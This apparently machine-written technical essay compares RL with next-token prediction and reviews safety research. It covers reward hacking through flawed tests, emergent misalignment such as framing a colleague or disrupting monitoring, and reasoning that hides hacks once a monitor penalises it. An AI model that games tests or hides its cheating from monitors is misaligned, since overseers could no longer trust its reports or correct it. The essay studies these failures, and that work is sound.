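Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to a complete answer y. The average reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Training can change only π, so the direction of steepest increase is the sum of R(y)∇π(y). By the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), which turns the sum back into an average over answers that the model samples:

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

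Next-token prediction follows the gradient E[∇log π(y)], where y is drawn from a collection of texts. The policy gradient differs only in that the model generates y and the reward R(y) weights each term. Tsilivis and colleagues describe RL as a guess-and-check procedure that trains on the guesses with a reward-weighted next-token loss.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out. With p as the model's success rate on the problem,

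∇J = p · E[∇log π(y) | y is correct]

A developer who threw away the wrong answers and ran next-token prediction on the rest would move the parameters in exactly this direction. The methods differ in how much weight they give to each problem:

| Method | Weight of a problem | At 1% success | At 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with large groups, no clipping or penalty | √(p/(1−p)) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
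| Prediction on one correct answer per problem | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The objective in the last row is the logarithm of the success rate, so training puts far more emphasis on hard problems, provided that somebody has found a correct answer to each.

GRPO also gives wrong answers a negative weight. With fresh samples, this doesn't change the average direction of the update, because subtracting the same baseline from every reward only reduces noise. The negative weight matters when the training program reuses old answers. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the program can keep improving its objective by making one wrong answer less and less likely, until the model breaks down. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing the wrong answers turns the objective into an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is stable.

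Fine-tuning on filtered answers is stable, but *Agent Q* (2024) reports that it tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly in reasoning. The equivalence between the two methods is also exact only for the first update. After that the model has changed, so a fixed file of filtered answers no longer represents what it would write, whereas RL keeps sampling new answers.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

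RL runs often include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective is then

J = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_base)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this objective aims at. The best possible model is

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, takes one step. Rearranging the objective gives

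J = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term is constant. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, only C earns a reward, and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies C's weight by e² ≈ 7.39:

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(r/β) | Probability at the optimum |
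|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

A and B keep their ratio of 7 to 2. The optimum has an average reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total of about 0.25. The base model scores 0.10, and a model that always answered C would score 1 − 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ −0.15. If the base model gave an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward could raise it, since zero times anything is zero.

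Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They note that supervised training also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Prediction minimizes KL(data, π), which is large when the model gives low probability to something people wrote. RL with a penalty minimizes KL(π, π*), which is large when the model writes things that are improbable under the target π*. Prediction therefore trains a model to cover everything in its data, while RL lets it drop answers as long as those it keeps are good.

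As β approaches zero, π* becomes the base model restricted to correct answers. Next-token prediction would learn the same distribution from an unlimited supply of filtered samples. If B and C were both correct, both methods would end at 67% for B and 33% for C. With no penalty at all, every split between B and C earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't preserve the base model's preference for B.

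### Where the formula stops describing training

For a right-or-wrong reward, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). The values of β that DeepSeek has used make this factor enormous:

| β | Factor on the odds | From 10% | From one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the example) | 7.4 | 45% | 7 in a billion |
| 0.04 (*DeepSeekMath*) | 7 × 10¹⁰ | Almost 100% | 98.6% |
| 0.001 (R1) | 10⁴³⁴ | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

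With a penalty this weak, the optimum hardly depends on how probable a correct answer was under the base model. R1's training also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which weakens the penalty further.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because of the divergence penalty, not the pursuit of reward, since maximizing reward alone makes the model collapse onto the highest-scoring outputs. That was a reasonable view of preference-based RL in 2022, but it fits R1 poorly, because R1 improved greatly with hardly any penalty. Collapsing onto correct answers does little harm in mathematics, though it would be a serious fault in a model that writes stories.

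GRPO doesn't have this optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that dividing by the standard deviation changes the result, and that GRPO's penalty effectively acts like the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. For the example above, with large groups and the same β of 0.5, their equations put answer C at about 84% instead of 45%. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives a different rule, which keeps the exponential form but replaces the reward with the standardized reward, recalculated in each round. Both analyses ignore clipping.

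Real runs also stop well before any optimum. In the table, the optimum with a penalty of 0.04 raises a one-in-a-billion answer to 98.6%. But even if R1-Zero had used all of its 5.3 million attempts on that one problem, it would have had only a 0.5% chance of ever producing the answer. The mathematical limit, a starting probability of exactly zero, rarely applies because a language model almost never gives a token zero probability. The practical limit is much stricter, because the answer must be likely enough for the model to produce it during training.

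The length of training can matter more than the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance. That distance is also awkward to measure. Training programs estimate it from samples, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that a popular estimator becomes extremely noisy when the two models being compared are far apart, so Cursor went back to a simpler one.

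Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one type of puzzle can therefore make a solution to another type more probable. This happened with Sun and colleagues' related Manufactoria puzzles, even though the model never earned a reward on the second type. The formula describes the penalty's effect well, but it is a poor guide to what a base model can become.

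### Distillation on the model's own answers

DeepSeek's V4 shows how far the two kinds of training can merge. Each of its field specialists went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, using different length penalties. For tasks that couldn't be checked mechanically, the model being trained also graded answers against written criteria, and RL improved both its grading and its answers.

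On-policy distillation, which replaced V3.2's last RL stage, then merged the specialists into one model. The student model writes an answer, and the specialists supply target probabilities for each token of it. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ, π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is its weight. The student is meant to follow the specialist that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a maths problem.

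Suppose the student gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence at this position is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

A method that takes less computation uses only the token the student wrote. Its estimate is −0.59 for one token and +1.61 for the other, which is right on average but very noisy. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the sum over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing those probabilities for every teacher would take too much memory. The system instead saves each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities as needed.

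In this stage, the student learns from its own answers, as in RL, but every token has a target, as in next-token prediction. The method that needs less compute runs on RL software and uses the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's as the advantage.

By the KL formula, if a specialist had reached the optimum π* for its reward, minimizing the student's divergence from it would be the same as maximizing that reward with a KL penalty. The student would be doing RL without anyone computing a reward. Real specialists have not reached that optimum, and each started from its own round of SFT, so the equivalence is only approximate. Still, it suggests that dropping the final RL stage removed much less RL from V4 than the change of name implies.

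Cursor added a smaller version of the same idea to RL for Composer 2.5. A rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint acts as a teacher for the same model without it. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's for that turn only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole rollout.

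### More than one loss in pretraining

Some models now use more than one loss even in pretraining. V4 keeps the multi-token prediction that DeepSeek introduced in V3. A small extra module takes the main network's internal state and the actual next token, and predicts the token after that. In the sentence about Paris, after "The capital of France", the main network has to predict "is" and the module has to predict "Paris". The module's training signal also reaches the main network, which may train it to compute information useful for predicting later tokens.

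V4 also needs a loss that has nothing to do with predicting text. Its layers contain hundreds of small subnetworks called experts, of which each token uses only a few, and a balance loss discourages the model from sending too many tokens in a passage to the same ones. For most of pretraining the total is roughly

L = L(next token) + 0.3 · L(token after next) + 0.0001 · L(balance)

DeepSeek trains its model to predict both the next token and the one after it. It gives the second loss a weight of 0.3, then lowers that weight to 0.1 later in training. If the two losses were equal in size before weighting, the second would account for about 23% of the total at the 0.3 weight.

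Cursor uses multi-token prediction for another purpose, to make Composer 2 run faster. It added layers to Kimi K2.5 that can draft several tokens for the main model to check at once, and trained these layers to match the main model's probabilities instead of the actual text. Knowing that a model uses multi-token prediction is therefore not enough to tell whether the technique affected what the model learned or only how fast it runs.

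### When prediction carries what RL produced

The loss function also doesn't show where the text came from. For R1, DeepSeek had an RL-trained model write solutions, kept the good ones and added general material, which made about 800,000 examples in total. DeepSeek then trained on these with ordinary next-token prediction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this round as continuing from the RL-trained model, but Guo and colleagues state that it restarted from the base model.

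A model trained from the base on those examples did about as well on AIME as R1-Zero did after its long RL run, and came close to the final R1. Its parameters had never been updated using a reward. Next-token prediction had transferred nearly all of the measured benefit of RL through text alone. Going by the loss alone, we would classify this model as a product of prediction, but any account of where its skill came from would have to include RL.

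The same can happen earlier in training. Millidge attributed much of RL's recent success to synthetic reasoning data in midtraining, and Tan and colleagues had a large model write thoughts into pretraining documents. Less is publicly known about full-scale pretraining. In its V4 model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes the pretraining data as mainly public and licensed material but doesn't say how much of it was written by models. Public web pages now contain a lot of text from RL-trained models, so some of it almost certainly enters pretraining even when a developer doesn't seek it out.

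Reuse also changes what the KL formula means from one generation to the next. Suppose a new base model learned to answer the three-answer question entirely from the RL-trained model's outputs. It would start with C at 45% instead of 10%, and another round of RL with the same β would raise C to 86%. In practice such text is only part of the training mix, so the effect is smaller. But the new base model's probabilities would already reflect earlier rewards, so measuring what RL adds to that model would understate RL's total contribution.

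### Five readings of the claim

"The objective stayed fixed" can mean at least five things:

- Developers still use the same loss in the pretraining stage.
- Next-token prediction still takes the largest share of training compute.
- Most of what a model knows still comes from next-token prediction.
- Models still generate text one token at a time.
- Next-token prediction is still what the final weights were last optimized for.

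The five agree for GPT-3, in its original 2020 version, and come apart for later models. For the model trained with RLP, which rewards thoughts that improve the next-token forecast, the table uses Nvidia's Qwen3-1.7B experiment:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Largest share of compute | Source of most knowledge | One token at a time? | Last optimized for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction | Yes | Next-token prediction |
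| DeepSeek-R1 | Next-token prediction, with extra terms | Next-token prediction, about 95% of chip-hours | Very probably pretraining | Yes | Rewards for correct, helpful and harmless answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Next-token prediction, with extra terms | Not published | Very probably pretraining | Yes | Matching the specialists' probabilities |
| Composer 2.5 | Next-token prediction | Training after the base, 85%; RL's part not published | Probably pretraining, including Cursor's own on code | Yes | Rewards on coding tasks, plus distillation from hints |
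| Qwen3-1.7B with RLP | Next-token prediction, then RLP's reward | Next-token prediction, by far | Next-token prediction | Yes | RLP's reward, or correct maths answers after post-training |

The entry for Composer 2.5 relies partly on the newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which reports that Cursor followed the recipe it had published for Composer 2.

#### The pretraining loss

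This is the best-supported reading. Every model in the table began with next-token prediction, and the extra terms in DeepSeek's loss add to that objective rather than replace it. This reading supports the view that one layer of AI development has persisted since GPT-3. However, a training stage can keep the same loss function and still become less influential. R1 and Composer 2.5 both began with next-token prediction, but training after the base model took about 5% of total training compute for R1 and 85% for Composer 2.5.

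RLP is the difficult case, because it keeps the quantity and changes the method. Let x be the real next token and c a thought that the model writes first. The average log-probability of x has the gradient

∇E[log p(x | c)] = E[log p(x | c) · ∇log π(c)] + E[∇log p(x | c)]

The term with ∇log π(c) makes helpful thoughts more probable. The term with ∇log p(x | c) is ordinary next-token prediction with the thought in view. RLP leaves that part out and updates the model only through its thoughts. (The introduction to the paper by Hatamizadeh and colleagues speaks of alternating with standard likelihood training, but the method section excludes a next-token loss.)

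They also prove that the average reward is a lower bound on how much the model's forecast improves when it is averaged over all possible thoughts. In the earlier example about the train's speed, the average reward was 0.29. Averaged over the four thoughts, the right token has a probability of 0.28, compared with 0.10 without a thought, so its log-probability improves by ln 2.8 ≈ 1.03.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* describes methods like RLP as converting next-token prediction into a "pseudo-reward". RLP therefore keeps the old objective if "objective" means the quantity that training improves, but replaces it with RL if the word means the rule that updates the parameters. The second meaning is closer to how engineers use the word "loss", but the first explains why RLP can use the same documents as pretraining.

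#### The share of compute

Next-token prediction clearly had the largest share of training compute until 2025, but it may no longer have it for some models. This reading is a weak basis for claims about lasting layers, because the answer can change without any change in method. For example, Cursor's 85% will probably fall when the company pretrains its own base model. The answer can also depend on the unit of measurement, as it does for Grok 4.

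#### The source of knowledge

For facts, there is fairly direct evidence from V4, which DeepSeek released in two sizes. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. They had almost the same amount of pretraining text and the same kind of post-training. SimpleQA-Verified tests whether a model can recall obscure facts:

| Version | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.1% | 55.2% |
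| Finished model, no reasoning | 23.1% | 45.0% |
| Finished model, maximum reasoning | 34.1% | 57.9% |

The base models' prompts included 25 example questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The much larger gap between the columns was 25 points before post-training and 24 points afterwards, so post-training barely narrowed it. By contrast, the two finished models scored 94.8% and 95.2% with maximum reasoning on a mathematics competition from February 2026. DeepSeek attributes the difference in knowledge to the larger model's greater capacity to retain information from pretraining.

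The result supports the view that pretraining supplies most of a model's facts, and it seems likely to keep doing so unless someone finds a more efficient way to store them. The result doesn't extend to everything a model can do. RL probably contributes far more to knowing how to recover from a failed test than to knowing a library's functions, though both are knowledge in the everyday sense. Reusing RL outputs complicates the picture further, because a later model may learn such skills by predicting the text of an earlier model's successful attempts.

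#### Token-by-token generation

All five models generate text one token at a time, but they would do so under any kind of training. A model trained from random parameters with RL alone would do the same. Even when extra layers draft several tokens ahead, the main model still checks each one against its own next-token probabilities.

The reading does identify a durable interface. Software for running language models can rely on it however the developer trained the model, and RL methods also use the token probabilities it provides. The interface would disappear with a different kind of model, such as one that drafts a whole passage and then revises all of it at once, but not with a larger RL budget.

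#### The last stage of training

On this reading, the claim has been false for years. Training for OpenAI's InstructGPT ended with RL in 2022, and the last stage of training has changed repeatedly since, perhaps as quickly as the models themselves. DeepSeek finished training R1 with RL in January 2025 and V4 with distillation 15 months later.

A model's last training stage also doesn't reliably show what shaped the model. V4's final loss contains no reward, yet the specialists it imitates learned from rewards. DeepSeek trained another model on 800,000 examples for R1. Its training ended with next-token prediction, as GPT-3's did, but it could solve competition problems because an RL-trained model had written the solutions it learned from.

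DeepSeek has mostly added stages to its pipeline. Between V3.2 and V4 it replaced one, the final round of mixed RL, but it still used RL for the specialists and next-token prediction for the base. Evidence that RL is displacing pretraining would be a developer leaving pretraining out, rather than a high RL share. Even Tan and colleagues, who used a judge from the first step of pretraining, updated their model by next-token prediction on the text the judge had chosen.

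## How does more reinforcement learning change a model's behaviour?

The mix of objectives matters for safety because developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet. They have to predict its behaviour in the rest, and the right way to do so depends on how they trained it. A model trained only to predict text should act like the people and characters in that text, while a model rewarded for results may do whatever raised its reward in training, including exploiting a faulty check. Current models have had both kinds of training, and good evidence supports both descriptions.

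### Characters and rewards

To continue a story well, a network has to track what each character knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. The disloyalty is the character's trait, and the same network would write a loyal friend if the story called for one.

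A chat assistant can be understood as one more character. The developer lays out a text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network writes the Assistant's lines. This essay credits the idea to writers going back to 2022. The idea suggests that a model's bad behaviour will resemble that of people, or of machines in fiction.

Rewards for results work differently, since they favour whatever passes the check. Suppose a model attempts programming problems honestly 99% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. In the other 1% it exploits a flaw in the tests, which always works. If RL simply trains on the attempts that pass, as in the parity task, each round multiplies the odds of exploiting the flaw by five (all numbers invented):

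| Rounds of RL | Attempts that exploit the flaw | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

The developer would see the pass rate climb from 21% to 89% while the model solved fewer and fewer problems, because more of its attempts would pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. In a real run, honest attempts would also improve, which would slow how quickly the exploit spread. This can happen without the model wanting a reward. If the tests had no flaw, the exploit would fail every time and the first round of training would remove it.

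### When reward hacking spreads

Learning to cheat on programming tests can make a model behave badly elsewhere, which is a greater worry than the cheating itself. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reports such a case. The team gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and ran RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which the cheats worked. The models that learned to cheat then behaved badly in unrelated tests, including tests of whether they would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault produces much broader ones.

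Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released the model or the tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems whose tests had three deliberate flaws. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the right format.

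In one version the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. In another the prompt said nothing, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the flaws. A misconfiguration also produced some runs with both. The team then gave the models Anthropic's six misalignment tests, with corrections to the grading. These are the results for runs in which the model learned to cheat (for the prompt-only version, the most misaligned runs):

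| How the model knew of the flaws | Model | Misaligned answers, average of six tests | Misaligned answers, Frame Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0%, 4.3% | 18%, 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 10.1%, 14.8% | 44%, 71% |
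| Both | Olmo 32B | 5.6% | 16% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% |

All four models learned to cheat in the prompted version, although the prompt included a request not to, and both Olmo models learned it from the documents alone. The wider misalignment was uneven across the six tests. In the run that averaged 12.8%, the Frame Colleague test accounted for more than four-fifths of the total. Two of the tests must have shown almost no misalignment in any of these runs, since the other four account for the whole average.

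The most useful comparison is with models that had the same RL on tasks without the flaws. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after learning to cheat than after honest training. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker, because its honestly trained version also became slightly more misaligned. In the runs that used both the prompt and the documents, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

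Training on the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B even before RL, so RL was not the only cause. Anthropic had not seen this increase in its own model. I think the reproduction confirms that the spread can happen, but not that it usually does.

### Why a change of instructions can stop the spread

Anthropic reported three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, adding more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting is the most informative because it leaves the cheating in place. The developer changes the training prompt to explicitly allow or request the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe the same effect in supervised training. A model trained to write insecure code can become hostile in unrelated conversations, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

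One explanation of how training changes a model's behaviour is based on what each training example implies about the Assistant's character. Similarly, a child learns to be a bully if adults praise bullying, but learns to act if they praise the child for playing a bully in a school play.

The argument resembles Bayesian updating, and a small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the network starts out treating the Assistant as helpful with probability 99% and malicious with probability 1%. A helpful character would cheat unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of cheating, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

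(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

If the prompt allows cheating and both characters would then cheat 80% of the time, the example carries no information about character and the probability stays at 1%. (The numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think that treating all fine-tuning as updating of this kind is somewhat too strong.)

Emergent misalignment therefore fits poorly with the view that RL replaces imitation. The reward produces the cheating, but a model that had only learned to pass tests would have no reason to frame a colleague in a conversation that doesn't reward it. The spread from cheating to other bad behaviour makes more sense if RL is changing a character that the network learned from text, where people who cheat also tend to do other bad things. This account may also help explain why results vary so much between models, since they start with different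 characters.

### How much of the pretrained character survives

Marks and colleagues generalise this in an essay for Anthropic's alignment blog. In their account, the network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and most of what users see follows from that character's traits.

Some of their evidence is behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI.

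Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Researchers who studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found an internal feature that strongly controlled it and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Another team found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles a helpful assistant. The direction already existed in the base models, where it seems to represent professional, helpful people. This fits the finding that RL changes only a minority of a model's parameters. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those learned later, so researchers may be finding the ones that suit the theory.

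One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and had the model continue the user's text with the result. One was a task the model prefers, and the other was a harmful task it avoids. In one example, the model gave the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The bias held across 50 variants. The base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, which is the correct prediction for a coin toss. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant was not speaking.

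Marks and colleagues discuss several ways goals could exist outside the Assistant character. The most extreme is an alien agent that merely plays the character. A milder one, which I find more plausible, is a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, if a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to adopt whichever character each user found most engaging. Each reply would still sound like a person, and no character would have engagement as a goal, but the system as a whole would pursue it.

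RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without imitating a human character, as AlphaZero showed in board games. Language models differ because they have already learned ways to act towards a goal in pretraining, and adapting these is probably easier than learning new ones. That advantage could shrink as developers do more RL, or train models on tasks that no human character performs, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

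### Reasoning and the final answer

A change in a model's character might show first in its chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why more RL might make the chain of thought less useful for this. In older post-training, people had written or judged nearly all the data that shaped the model. When the reward depends only on the outcome, nothing directly favours reasoning that people can read, so the model's reasoning could drift away from readable English as RL compute grows.

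Models' reasoning shows signs of drift, such as R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. Reasoning excerpts published by OpenAI contain odd phrases such as "inspect vantage of conversation", but they remain recognizably English and a reader can still follow them. The excerpts also show models considering how somebody might check their work.

Readable reasoning can still be misleading if it has little to do with what the model then does. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, produced this problem in chess. (Their study, presented at ICML 2026, is separate from that of Shen and colleagues on dividing compute.) They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave copies of it different kinds of supervised fine-tuning:

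- Best Move: the model sees a board and immediately names the best move.
- Best Line: the model sees a board and writes the best sequence of four to six moves by alternating players, followed by how much the position improves.

Both datasets also included smaller amounts of other chess material. Each copy then went through RL on four tasks, such as choosing a move or listing a piece's legal moves. Rewards depended on the answers, not on whether the reasoning was accurate. Another language model judged whether the reasoning matched the final answer.

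The two copies ended up about equally strong, but after RL the Best Move model often wrote reasoning that was disconnected from the move it played. The Best Line model's reasoning mostly still matched its moves. The mismatched moves were good, and the improvement did not come from longer answers. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move model had learned to pick a strong move without reasoning in words, which it did poorly, so the text may have been a justification for a move it had already chosen.

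The way RL assigns credit makes this plausible. If the model would play the same move whatever it wrote beforehand, good and bad reasoning earn the same reward, so training doesn't consistently favour either. With Best Line data, the model had practised working through a sequence of moves, so its written analysis could help it find the answer.

RL was therefore necessary for the mismatch but not sufficient, because the outcome also depended on earlier training. RL also reduced false statements about the board in every version's reasoning, although the training did not reward this. The study covers only one model and one game, and the faithfulness scores rely on a language model's judgement.

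### Pressure on the reasoning itself

Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty can also produce reasoning that does not match behaviour. With the penalty at 0.02, Olmo 32B more often cheated while writing as if it were solving the problem properly. With no penalty, it tended to discuss the cheat openly, but those runs also showed more of the wider misalignment.

This is surprising because the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the starting model's proportions among answers that earn the same reward, so it should not favour silent cheating over open cheating. Training may have found a shortcut, keeping most of the model's reasoning close to what it would have written before and changing only the part that earned the reward. Whatever the cause, the penalty should keep a model close to its pretrained behaviour, yet it made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its actions. The chess study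 used no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only cause of such mismatches.

The clearest evidence on the effects of penalising a model's reasoning comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

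The 61% figure makes the change look larger than it was in one respect and hides it in another. Take 100 hacks at the start of training, and assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, openly mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth, so the model must have used fewer of these terms even when it mentioned a hack. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen sharply when it had increased.

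Google also did a comparable run in which the reward was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Both runs used RL, which suggests that the penalty caused the difference. The experiment therefore tests the effect of what developers reward, not how much RL they use. If anything, the second run is mild evidence that more RL does not by itself make a model stop mentioning its shortcuts, at least over a small run.

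Leaving a model's written reasoning out of the reward reduces the pressure to hide cheating there but does not remove it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that if developers use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the flaws that remain will tend to be those that models exploited without writing about them. Over many training runs, that could favour models that cheat without mentioning it, even though no reward ever depended on the text.

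Training can also strengthen the link between reasoning and behaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage that raises the mutual information between the chain of thought C and the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. If two outputs are equally likely and a reader can always tell from the reasoning which one will follow, the mutual information is 1 bit. It is zero if the reasoning is unrelated to the output.

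The team tested this on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful to a monitor. The extra training restored most or all of the lost usefulness. It also made ordinary models' unsafe behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning. A private code could score as well on this formula as plain English, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee readable text. The improvement for monitors suggests that the models did not use such a code in these tests.

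### More RL or worse rewards?

Most of these experiments change something other than the amount of RL. The chess study varied the data used before RL. The UK team trained its honest baselines in the same way but with sound tests, and Google's comparison varied whether the reward function had access to the reasoning. In each case a similar RL method produced quite different behaviour, so we can't tell from a high RL share alone whether a model will cheat or hide its reasons.

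The amount of RL still matters when the reward has a flaw, because more training gives the model more chances to find it. Suppose a model stumbles on an exploit once in a million attempts. A run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a run of 5.3 million attempts, like R1-Zero's, has a chance of more than 99%. Once the model has found the exploit, further training makes it more common, as in the invented example above. Whether doubling the amount of RL is harmful could therefore depend on the set of tasks.

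Only a few of the observations above track behaviour as RL continues. The UK team measured misalignment at successive checkpoints of one Olmo 7B run, but that run rewarded cheating throughout. For most of its other runs, the team chose a checkpoint just after cheating peaked. Google tracked mentions of hacking during its second run, on a small scale, and found little change over time.

Released models are also hard to compare because developers usually add safety training after the RL that builds capabilities. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader noted that OpenAI's o3 scored lower than two other checkpoints, one of them labelled as late in RL. The reader tentatively concluded that RL for capabilities creates a drive towards reward, or towards appearing good, which later safety training removes or masks. If so, the released model would be a poor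 guide to what the RL had done. But a difference between two checkpoints cannot show whether safety training removed the drive or only masked it.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did not find that the persona account became a worse guide to the largest models during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think it could become much less useful if post-training grows far beyond that, though they also point out that each new base model is trained on more text about earlier AI assistants, which may give the Assistant character a firmer basis in pretraining. Their impression carries some weight because they work closely with these models, but it isn't a measurement. Cursor's figures also suggest that some developers have since used considerably more compute for later training than for pretraining.

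A direct test would use RL to train copies of one base model on the same tasks for very different lengths of time, and examine them before any safety training. One set of copies would be trained with reliable checks on their answers, and another with checks that have known flaws. Large developers already save checkpoints during long RL runs, so they could do much of this without training a new model.
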